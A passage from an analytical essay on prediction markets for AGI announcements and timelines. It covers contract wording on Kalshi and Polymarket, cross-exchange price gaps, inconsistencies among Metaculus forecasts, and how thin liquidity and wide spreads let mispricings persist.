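|---|---|---|---|
| Who must speak | OpenAI or an official representative | OpenAI | The company, "officially" |
| What they must say | That OpenAI "has created" an AGI | That OpenAI has "attained" AGI | Explicitly that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI |
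| Near misses | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" don't count |
| Evidence | Information from OpenAI, and also a consensus of credible reporting | OpenAI | The company, the US securities regulator's database and 19 news organizations |

"By December 31" and "before January 1" are the same deadline. Kalshi requires an explicit claim only in its any-company rule, so that requirement can't explain the gap between the two OpenAI contracts unless traders assume Kalshi would also apply it to its OpenAI contract.

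ClearMarket gives Polymarket's rule a C for clarity. The rule relies on several sources, with no procedure for resolving conflicts between them, and leaves the decision to judgment without naming a specific source. ClearMarket also notes that only approved accounts can propose this contract's result, which is more restrictive than Polymarket's usual procedure.

The differences matter only for some announcements. If OpenAI published a statement that it had achieved AGI, all three contracts would pay. If its chief executive instead said in an interview, "We've built AGI," Polymarket's contract would very probably pay, because its rule mentions official representatives. Kalshi would have to decide whether an interview is an announcement by OpenAI, and whether it is "official" enough for the any-company contract. If OpenAI presented an "AGI-level" system and newspapers reported that it had built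 AGI, the any-company contract would not pay, but a Polymarket trader could cite the credible reporting to argue for Yes.

In that last case, Polymarket's OpenAI contract could pay out while Kalshi's any-company contract did not, so the OpenAI outcome is not strictly a subset of the any-company outcome. That makes it easy to justify pricing the OpenAI contract one point higher.

The eight-point gap between the two OpenAI contracts is much harder to justify. A trader who held No on Polymarket and Yes on Kalshi would lose both stakes if Polymarket resolved Yes and Kalshi resolved No, and collect two dollars in the reverse case. The gap is fair only if the first outcome is eight percentage points more likely than the second. So at least eight of Polymarket's 13 points would have to come from announcements that Kalshi would reject. Traders would have to believe that a loose or disputed claim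 was more likely than a clear one, and that Kalshi would reject nearly all the loose ones.

Earlier prices make this even less plausible. During 2025, prices implied a 27% chance of an OpenAI announcement that year on Polymarket, whose contract had the same wording as the current one, and 24% on Kalshi. Late in the year, The Information reported that the chance of an announcement in 2026 was between 11% and 15% on the two exchanges, without specifying which was higher. If Kalshi was lower, its price was 73% of Polymarket's then and 89% in the earlier comparison. Applying those ratios to Polymarket's 13% gives a Kalshi price of roughly 9.5 to 11.5 cents. On this estimate, the wording accounts for at most three or four of the eight points in June, and the rest comes from different traders, old prices or both.

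### The same event at two prices

Gaps like this one are common. Gebele and Matthes examined whether prediction markets obey the law of one price, the principle that identical goods should cost the same everywhere. They studied 102,275 events on ten real-money exchanges from 2018 to August 2025, leaving out Manifold and Metaculus because their prices involve no financial risk.

The exchanges share no identifier for events, so the researchers had to work out which markets matched. For each event, a program found the twenty markets on other exchanges with the most similar descriptions, and a language model compared their rules in detail. A person then checked 1,000 of the harder pairs and reached nearly the same judgments. About 6% of the events had an equivalent, contained or otherwise linked market on another exchange. Those events usually stayed open for weeks, whereas the median market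 lasted little more than a day.

Even among the most heavily traded linked markets, prices typically stayed two to four points away from where they should have been after trading costs. The equivalent pairs fell into two groups. In one, a guaranteed profit seemed to exist almost all the time, mostly because prices on one exchange were consistently higher. In the other, fees and spreads nearly always offset the price difference. Gebele and Matthes used midpoints and typical spreads rather than actual offers, so traders may not have been able to make some of these profits. Still, stale prices would not usually produce a lasting difference in one direction.

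They attribute the persistence of these gaps to the cost of holding both contracts. No exchange accepts a position on another exchange as an offset, so a trader must pay for both sides in full and wait for the result. As with reversals, the wait matters most for distant deadlines. A pair bought in June 2026 with a four-cent gap and settling at the end of 2029 would have earned a little over 1% a year.

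Gebele and Matthes's main example is the 2024 US presidential election, with more than $3 billion of trading on Polymarket and more than $1 billion on Kalshi. Before the result, the prices for a Trump victory differed by about three cents on average and by up to seven for sustained periods. The platforms' rules also differed, as Polymarket paid when the media called the race and Kalshi paid on the inauguration. Gebele and Matthes therefore treat any outcome that pays on Kalshi as one that also pays on Polymarket, but not necessarily the reverse.

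That guarantees a profit only when Kalshi's contract costs more. When Polymarket's costs more, the difference could be a fair price for the chance that the networks declare a winner who never takes office. Gebele and Matthes report the gap as the highest price minus the lowest, without showing which market's price was higher, so their three cents is an upper limit on the inconsistency. The AGI gap is larger than any they describe as sustained in that election, and the AGI market has a tiny fraction of the trading.

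Small differences in wording sometimes mean that two contracts cover different events. Kalshi settles its New York temperature contracts with readings from Central Park, while Polymarket uses LaGuardia Airport, where the temperature is often different. Both the language model and the person checking it missed this difference.

Contracts on stock market listings can differ widely in price even when their definitions are nearly the same. *Prediction-Market Pricing of the 2026 Mega-IPOs* (Armani, 2026) compares contracts on when SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic would go public. Kalshi pays when a company confirms its offering, and Polymarket pays when the shares start trading, normally one or two business days later. For SpaceX, the two prices stayed within a point or two of each other for most of the period. For Anthropic, in late June, Kalshi's price implied a 60% chance of going public by 30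 September, while Polymarket's implied 21%.

Containment holds in the Anthropic case, because shares can't trade before the company confirms the offering. The prices still make little sense together. They imply a 39% chance that Anthropic would confirm by the deadline but start trading after it, which would require it to confirm in the last day or two of September. The gap more likely arose because two separate groups of traders held different views and, as Armani also notes, nobody was trading one contract against the other. The Polymarket contracts on Anthropic had attracted only $12,000 of trading three weeks earlier. Armani attributes the gap to uncertainty about whether the listing would fall before or after the deadline, but that would move both contracts almost equally.

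### Announcing AGI and having it

A gap between a contract on an AGI announcement and a market on AGI itself is never an inconsistency, but it can set a minimum on the chance of a premature claim. If event A has probability a and event B has probability b, then A happens without B with a probability of at least a − b. Polymarket's price for an OpenAI announcement before 2027 was 12% in early June, and Manifold's price for AGI before 2027 was 3% in a copy from some time after 8 February. These prices imply at least a 9% chance, three-quarters of the Polymarket price, that OpenAI would announce an AGI that Manifold's judges would not recognize. The two prices come from different months and different traders, so the figure is only a rough guide.

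Metaculus asked forecasters whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of releasing it, and the answer was no.

The gap is similar for longer deadlines. Solflare put the chance that some company would announce AGI before 2031 at 73% on 8 June. Metaculus's median date for the first "general AI" was 8 November 2030 in a copy from between July and October 2026, or about even odds before 2031. By the same subtraction, more than 20 points of the Kalshi price would be for announcements of systems that don't meet Metaculus's definition.

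That definition is demanding in ways a press release needn't be. According to *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reproduces the criteria, a single system must do four things:

- hold a two-hour conversation, including images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine
- assemble a complicated 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions
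- answer 90% of the questions in a broad academic test, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt

Metaculus's requirement that the AI assemble a model car has attracted the most criticism, because an AI system could do any intellectual job without controlling a robot. A forecaster who expects excellent software and slow robotics would therefore predict an earlier date for AGI on Manifold than on Metaculus.

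In 2025, the two sites differed in just that direction. Manifold's yearly ladder gave AGI a 47% chance before 2028 and 57% before 2029, so even odds fell within 2028, while the Metaculus median was around the middle of 2030. Since then the order has reversed:

| Date | Manifold | Metaculus, general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Even odds in 2028 | Median mid-2030 |
| Late 2025 | Even odds around 2036 | Median June 2033 |
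| February 2026 | No figure for even odds | Median 2033 |
| Mid-2026 onward | Average year 2046, in a separate market | Median November 2030 |

The late-2025 Manifold figure is from The Information, and the Metaculus figure is from an October copy of the site. The February median is from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. The review also gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2029.

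Manifold's dates moved back by about eight years in less than a year, but this shift should not be read as a judgment about AI progress, because the resolution rules were in dispute at the time. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, part of the yearly ladder, traders debated whether AGI should mean passing an extreme version of the Turing test, in which experts question a machine and a person for hours, or being able to replace a remote worker. One participant noted that many traders seemed to have bet No because they believed the ladder's creator would not accept any Turing test. Stricter resolution rules can move the dates back even if expectations about the technology stay the same.

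The same participant reported general agreement that passing a long Turing test was at least necessary for AGI. If the AGI market's rules included that condition, containment would apply, so "AGI before 2030" should not cost more than "an AI passes the test before 2030". Without that condition, the two markets seem related, but containment would not apply.

The 2046 in the table comes from Manifold's *AGI When?*, which concerns a Turing test and was at 2031 in a copy from about April 2025. It is an average, so it can't be compared directly with the even-odds dates above it. A few very late dates can pull an average far from the median. For example, a forecaster who put 60% on 2030 and 40% on 2070 would have an average of 2046 and a median of 2030. The market's description also gives two sets of testing criteria, one from a Metaculus question and one from a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch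 Kapor, so its traders may have different tests in mind.

### The Metaculus puzzle

Metaculus has been accused of a more specific inconsistency among three of its own questions. One is about the first general AI. Another is about "weakly general" AI, which has to pass an easier Turing test, score 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns, match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The third, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* by Metaculus member casens (2021), is about the time from weak AGI to what its title calls "superintelligent AI".

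When *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* appeared, the median date was 14 April 2026 for weak AGI and 26 January 2031 for general AI, about 57 months later. But the median answer to the third question was 25.82 months.

The copies of the post are undated, but the third question opened on 30 December 2021, so the post can't be older than that. By mid-November 2024, a copy of the page by casens showed a median gap of 42 months, with weak AGI expected in October 2027. The post's April 2026 forecast was therefore very probably made between those dates. The post was not the first complaint. In *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer asked how general AI could arrive 11 years after weak AI when superintelligence was expected about ten months after the first AGI. A reply said people had already pointed out this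 inconsistency at least twice.

According to the post, the third question uses the same definition of its endpoint as the general AI question, although its title might suggest otherwise. Forecasters who took "superintelligent" literally would have given a longer gap, which would make the 26 months more puzzling. A difference in the starting point is a more likely explanation. The post says it is unclear which definition of weak AGI the third question used, and forecasters who imagined something more capable than a system that passes the four easy tests would expect less time to remain.

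One commenter suggested that Metaculus "traders" had left an arbitrage opportunity open, but nobody trades on Metaculus. The most important reply was about arithmetic. Averages can be subtracted: for a single consistent forecaster, the average gap always equals the difference between the average dates. Medians can't. Suppose a forecaster considers three scenarios equally likely, with all times in months from now:

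| Scenario | Weak AGI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots improve quickly, robots slowly | 12 | 96 | 84 |
| Both arrive soon | 24 | 48 | 24 |
| Both arrive late | 60 | 84 | 24 |
| Median | 24 | 84 | 24 |
| Average | 32 | 76 | 44 |

This forecaster's median dates are 60 months apart, but their median gap is 24 months. These figures are close to the 57 and 26 months on Metaculus, yet the forecaster's estimates are consistent. The average gap equals the difference between the average dates, 76 − 32 = 44 months.

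An invented example shows only that such a combination is possible, but the Metaculus forecasts have the lopsided shape that tends to produce it. In October 2025 the median gap was 32.8 months, with the middle half of the distribution between 9 and 135 months. Because of the long upper tail, adding this gap to an uncertain starting date moves the median date later by more than the median gap. A rough calculation, which fits smooth curves to the quartiles and assumes that the length of the gap is unrelated to the date of weak AGI, gives a general AI median about 70 months after the weak AGI median. The actual medians, 27 September 2027 and June 2033, were about 69 months apart.

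This calculation removes the evidence that Metaculus forecasters were inconsistent, but it doesn't prove that their beliefs were consistent, because it assumes that the gap and the starting date are unrelated. The same explanation probably covers the original figures, 57 and 26 months, which are in much the same proportion. It is less likely to explain the older complaint, because lopsided distributions would have to be extreme to turn ten months into 11 years.

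The puzzle has since shrunk. In the latest copy, Metaculus has median dates of 3 September 2027 for weak AGI and 8 November 2030 for general AI, which are 38 months apart, while its median forecast for the gap itself is 28.1 months. If slow progress toward weak AGI always meant equally slow progress from there to general AI, the median dates would be 28 months apart. If the two stages were unrelated, the same rough calculation would put them about 50 months apart. Because 38 months is between those figures, a consistent forecaster could hold all three medians.

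The other replies concern who forecasts and when. About 1,800 people have answered the weak AGI question and 1,900 the general AI one, but only 357 have answered the question about the gap. A different group can have a different median even if each member is consistent. Suppose three of five forecasters expect a gap of 60 months and the other two expect 24. If all five give dates, but only one of the three and both of the others answer the gap question, the median answer is 24 months even though most of the five expect 60.

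Old forecasts could have a similar effect. Forecasts of a date, unlike forecasts of a duration, become outdated as time passes without the event. Someone who chose April 2026 for weak AGI and never updated that forecast would keep the median early, making the gap between weak AGI and general AI look longer than current forecasters believe it is. In the newest copy, a quarter of the probability for weak AGI lies before 23 September 2026, around the time the copy was made, so at least some of its forecasts were probably outdated. The October 2025 figures can be explained without either effect, and the three published medians aren't enough to tell how much each one contributes.

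## What the inconsistencies show about liquidity and attention

A reversal looks like a sign that nobody is watching the market. Sometimes that is the right reading, but at least four things can put two displayed prices in the wrong order or too far apart, and each leaves different evidence:

| Cause | What the data look like | Closest case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old last price | The last price is outside the current bid and ask, and the reversal disappears at the midpoint | Early April: January 2030 displayed at 58¢ while a buyer offered 61¢ |
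| Wide spread | One contract last traded at its ask and the other at its bid, while the current quotes are in order | 8 June: January 2030 at 72¢, January 2031 at 69¢ |
| News reaching one deadline first | One contract's bid and ask jump after a dated event, and its neighbor's follow later | No clear case |
| Different beliefs or wording | The gap lasts and always points the same way, even between fresh prices | 17 June: OpenAI before 2027 at 13% on Polymarket and 5% on Kalshi |

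All contracts in Kalshi's any-company ladder share one rule, so wording can't explain a reversal within it. Different beliefs can explain one, but only if different people trade neighboring deadlines. Either wording or beliefs could explain a gap between exchanges. Wording probably accounts for at most three or four of the eight points in the June gap, so much of the rest may come from disagreement between two groups of traders.

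The reversal of 21 April is the hardest to place, because it survived at the midpoint. The bids and asks on the two dates show how it arose:

| Deadline | Bid and ask, early April | Bid and ask, 21 April |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 59¢ and 63¢ | 56¢ and 65¢ |
| January 2030 | 61¢ and 62¢ | 54¢ and 62¢ |

The ask for January 2030 was 62 cents both times, and the midpoint for January 2029 moved by only half a cent, but the best bid for January 2030 dropped from 61 cents to 54. A buyer may have canceled an order, or a seller may have accepted it and nobody posted another, so the bid could have dropped without anyone changing their mind about AGI. This lowered the January 2030 midpoint from 61.5 to 58 cents, which was enough to put the two deadlines in the wrong order.

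A wide spread can therefore reverse midpoints as well as last prices. It also protects the reversal from traders who would remove it. If m₁ and m₂ are the midpoints of the earlier and later contracts and s₁ and s₂ are their spreads, the earlier bid exceeds the later ask only when

m₁ − m₂ > (s₁ + s₂) / 2

In early April, the two spreads were 4 cents and 1 cent, so a trader could have made a riskless profit, before fees, from a midpoint reversal of more than 2.5 cents. By 21 April the spreads had widened to 9 and 8 cents, which raised the threshold to 8.5 cents. The actual reversal was 2.5 cents, which would only have matched the early April threshold.

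Finding no executable reversals is evidence of careful pricing only where spreads are narrow. A ladder with no posted offers can't have an executable reversal, however neglected it is.

### How little money was involved

Open interest on Kalshi's any-company ladder was small in April, and almost no contracts had changed hands in the 24 hours before the 21 April snapshot:

| Deadline | Open interest, 21 April | Spread, early April | Spread, 21 April |
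|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | about 4,110 | 5¢ | unknown |
| January 2029 | 855 | 4¢ | 9¢ |
| January 2030 | unknown | 1¢ | 8¢ |
| January 2031 | 1,725 | 5¢ | unknown |

The contracts on an announcement before 2029 totaled $855, counted at a dollar each. A four-cent error in their price is worth $34 to all the holders combined, and few people would check a price every day for a share of that.

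Small stakes also help to explain the wide spreads. If news breaks while a market maker is away, a faster trader can accept the maker's offer at the old price. Suppose a maker expects to earn two cents on an ordinary trade, and a piece of news moves the contract's fair price by nine cents, about the size of the jumps in the July 2026 contract that spring. The maker then loses seven cents a contract and needs between three and four ordinary trades of the same size to win it back. That happens quickly when trades come every few minutes, but on a contract that hardly trades, it makes more sense to quote a wide spread or not to quote at all. Lack of attention therefore leads to lack of liquidity, because makers who don't plan to watch a market protect themselves by offering worse prices.

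In a 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk, the builder of Google's current internal prediction market examined Kalshi and Polymarket markets from January 2024 to early March 2026 and classified 6,797 of them as potentially useful to somebody other than the bettors. The median market in this group now attracts about $42,000 of trading. By comparison, traders had exchanged 5,024 of the July 2026 AGI contracts by early April, worth at most $5,024 in total.

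The writer also found that among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter markets, the relationship was not statistically significant. The AGI contracts are in the long group, so their thin trading is a reason to trust them less. But the accuracy scores cover prices no more than 90 days before settlement, and the January 2031 contract has four years to run. The comparison also can't separate the effect of volume from other differences between popular long-running questions and obscure ones.

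The essay's writer considers AI markets in particular too low in quality to help anyone make a decision, but the examples are weekly bets on which company has the best model, not the AGI ladders. The writer now runs a company that provides AI forecasters, a rival product.

Polymarket's contract on OpenAI was busier, but not by much. A list of its trades on Struct from May has 50 entries over about three days, involving 16 accounts. Twenty-six are for less than $10, and only four are for more than $100. The two largest, $909 and $1,860, are purchases of No by the same account and make up three-quarters of the money on the list. A second account took the other side of the entire $909 purchase. A handful of people effectively set that week's price of about 12 cents.

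### A busier ladder that stayed in order

In June, the contracts in Kalshi's OpenAI ladder each had open interest of between 64,000 and 122,000, at least 15 times that of every any-company contract in the April table. No later deadline in the ladder was priced below an earlier one. That looks like evidence that prices are more consistent across deadlines when more money is in the market.

The comparison with the OpenAI ladder is weak evidence, because that ladder's three widely spaced deadlines are much easier to keep in order. Its contracts have also had about two more years to collect holders. A fair comparison would need two ladders with the same deadlines and different amounts of money.

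High open interest did not prevent another kind of inconsistency, a price gap between platforms. The 2027 OpenAI contract on this ladder was priced eight points below the Polymarket contract on the same event. Some holders may have bought in 2025 and not checked the price since, so open interest doesn't show how many people would trade today, or at what price.

### Did the news reach one deadline before another?

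The idea that traders update one deadline and neglect the next makes a prediction. After the first contract moves, its neighbors should catch up.

Between 8 and 21 April, the price of the any-company contract for January 2027 ranged from 30 cents down to 13. The cause is unknown, as it was for the sudden moves that Octagon AI listed on the same ladder up to 8 April.

Prices for later deadlines barely reacted. From early April to 21 April, the July and October 2027 contracts each fell by two cents, to 39 and 38, and the January 2029 midpoint fell by half a cent. If traders had become more doubtful about 2026 and kept their views about later years, these prices should have fallen much further. In early April the displayed prices implied an 18% hazard for the first half of 2027, since (41 − 28) / 72 = 0.18. With the same hazard and a January 2027 price of 13 cents, the July 2027 contract would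 have been worth 13 + 0.18 × 87, or about 29 cents, which is ten cents below its actual price.

So far this fits the idea that the later deadlines were slow to adjust, but their prices then rose over the following weeks, when they should have fallen. By 8 June, January 2029 was at 64 cents on Solflare and January 2030 at 71. The price for January 2027 was 12 cents on 17 June, so its April fall had lasted, but the other deadlines never followed it down.

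Two explanations remain, and neither requires traders to have missed any news about AI. Traders may have thought the announcement would slip from 2026 to 2027 or 2028 without becoming less likely overall, which is a consistent view that would lower only the prices for the nearest deadlines. Or a few holders may have sold when there were hardly any bids, and the price then stayed low because a low price became reasonable as the months passed.

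The nearer deadlines offer a sharper check, because an announcement before October 2026 would also be one before 2027. In early April, the October contract had last traded at 19 cents and had a bid of 16. When the January 2027 contract reached 13, either October had already fallen by several cents, or it was priced up to six cents above January, a larger reversal than any of the seven in the spring snapshots. Buying January at 13 and selling October at 16 would have left a little over a cent after fees, for a wait of more than five months, so even an alert trader could reasonably have ignored the opportunity.

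The April fall also shows why counting reversals is a poor way to measure attention. When the price for a near deadline drops and the later ones stay where they were, the gap between them widens and the ladder looks more orderly than before. A stale price causes a reversal only if the price for an earlier deadline rises past it or the price for a later one falls past it. On a ladder with wide gaps, most neglect would therefore never produce a reversal.

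A better test needs news with a known date. One candidate is Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's declaration on a podcast in March that AGI had arrived (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). The July 2026 contract jumped on 28 March, the day PredictMarketCap showed the April 2028 contract above the July 2028 one. But it had fallen back by 1 April, which would be odd if traders thought the remark mattered.

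A much clearer event came in September, when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model and its president, Greg Brockman, declared the start of the "AGI era" (TechSpot, 2026). On Sunday 6 September, Huang wrote that Astra had achieved AGI. Neither statement plainly meets Kalshi's any-company rule, because Huang was speaking about another company's model and announcing an era is not quite an explicit claim to have achieved AGI. Polymarket's rule refers to official representatives and credible reporting, so its traders had more reason to hope for a Yes resolution.

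Stock traders had their first chance to respond on the Tuesday after a long weekend. Shares in CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15% that day, while Nvidia's fell 2%, according to Roytburg.

Kalshi's trade history for the same week would show how AGI traders responded. Suppose the news had raised the chance of an announcement before 2027 from June's 12% to 30%, without changing traders' estimates of the chance in later years if none came before 2027. The price for "before 2030", 70 cents in June, should then have risen to about 76, because 1 − 0.70 × (0.30 / 0.88) = 0.76. If attention were the problem, the near contract would have jumped within hours while the distant one stayed near 70 for days. If wording were the problem, Polymarket's contract would have risen and Kalshi's wouldn't. If traders had dismissed both statements as marketing, no prices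 would have moved. Even if traders had neglected the distant contract, the earlier deadline wouldn't have been priced above the later one, because the two were 58 cents apart in June.

### The market its traders forgot

The clearest case of neglect comes from a Manifold market unrelated to AI. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, one trader noticed that a market on whether Donald Trump would be president on 1 January 2026 was priced ten points higher than markets on him winning the election. Barring very strange events, he could not be president on that date without winning, so the first price should have been no higher than the second. The trader thought people had forgotten the market, and made a profit in mana from this and similar mistakes.

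In the online discussion that followed, one person blamed Manifold's play money, arguing that the original traders would have kept watching the market if they'd had real money at stake. The argument is plausible, and Kalshi's spring prices give it some support, since the largest reversal there was four cents, less than half the size of the error on Manifold.

But the comparison is unfair, because the trader picked the Manifold market for its bad pricing, whereas the Kalshi figures come from whatever days a tracker happened to save. Manifold's ladder for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark stayed in order even with play money. In June, Polymarket and Kalshi, which both use real money, differed by eight points, nearly as much as the gap on Manifold.

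Another participant in the same discussion made the better point that when a market has only tens or hundreds of real dollars in offers, people skilled enough to correct it have more profitable things to do. The $855 staked on the January 2029 contract is in that range. Real money gives holders a reason to pay attention in proportion to their stake, and the stakes on the far deadlines of the AGI ladder were tiny.

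Neglected prices can last longer on Kalshi than on Manifold, even though Kalshi's traders have more to lose. Manifold's automated market maker always trades at something close to the displayed price, so the person who found this neglected market could bet against it immediately. On Kalshi, the last price of a neglected market is left over from an earlier trade. Market makers have usually canceled their offers or widened their spreads since then, so someone who notices the mistake has nobody to trade with near that price.

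The same Manifold trader found that a small bet can move a neglected price. In a market on Kamala Harris's chances with each possible running mate, the price for Gretchen Whitmer had dropped to 38%. A bet of 140 mana, worth less than 20 cents, raised it to 44%, and Manifold's politics newsletter then cited the figure as evidence that Whitmer was a strong choice. Its writer later conceded that this was sloppy. Trackers that copy Kalshi's last prices run a similar risk, because a single small sale can set the displayed chance of an AGI announcement.

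### Orderly prices can still be wrong

A ladder can satisfy the ordering rules even if all its prices are too high or too low. The prices for January 2029, 2030 and 2031 were in order both on 28 March and in Solflare's display of 8 June, yet the chance of an announcement before 2030 rose by 14 points between the two dates. That is more than three times the largest reversal of the spring. New information might justify the rise, but a reader can't tell by checking only for reversals.

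A price can be badly wrong without conflicting with any other price. An essay in Asterisk describes a December 2021 Kalshi contract on whether Germany would record more than 35,000 COVID cases in the last week of the year. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved Yes. Kalshi's pandemic markets at the time averaged about $8,000 of trading each, which the essay's writer considers too little to be credible. Some of the AGI contracts had less trading than that.

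A reader who wants only a rough probability can ignore a small reversal. On 21 April, the contract for an announcement before 2030 had a bid of 54 cents, a last price of 58 and an ask of 62, and isotonic regression would give 60. All four imply a chance somewhat above even.

A four-cent error is small beside a probability of 60%, but it matters much more to someone asking about 2029 alone. The chance of an announcement in that year is the January 2030 price minus the January 2029 price. On the quotes of 21 April, it could be anywhere from zero to six percentage points, with the upper limit being the January 2030 ask of 62 cents minus the January 2029 bid of 56. A four-cent error could account for most of that range.
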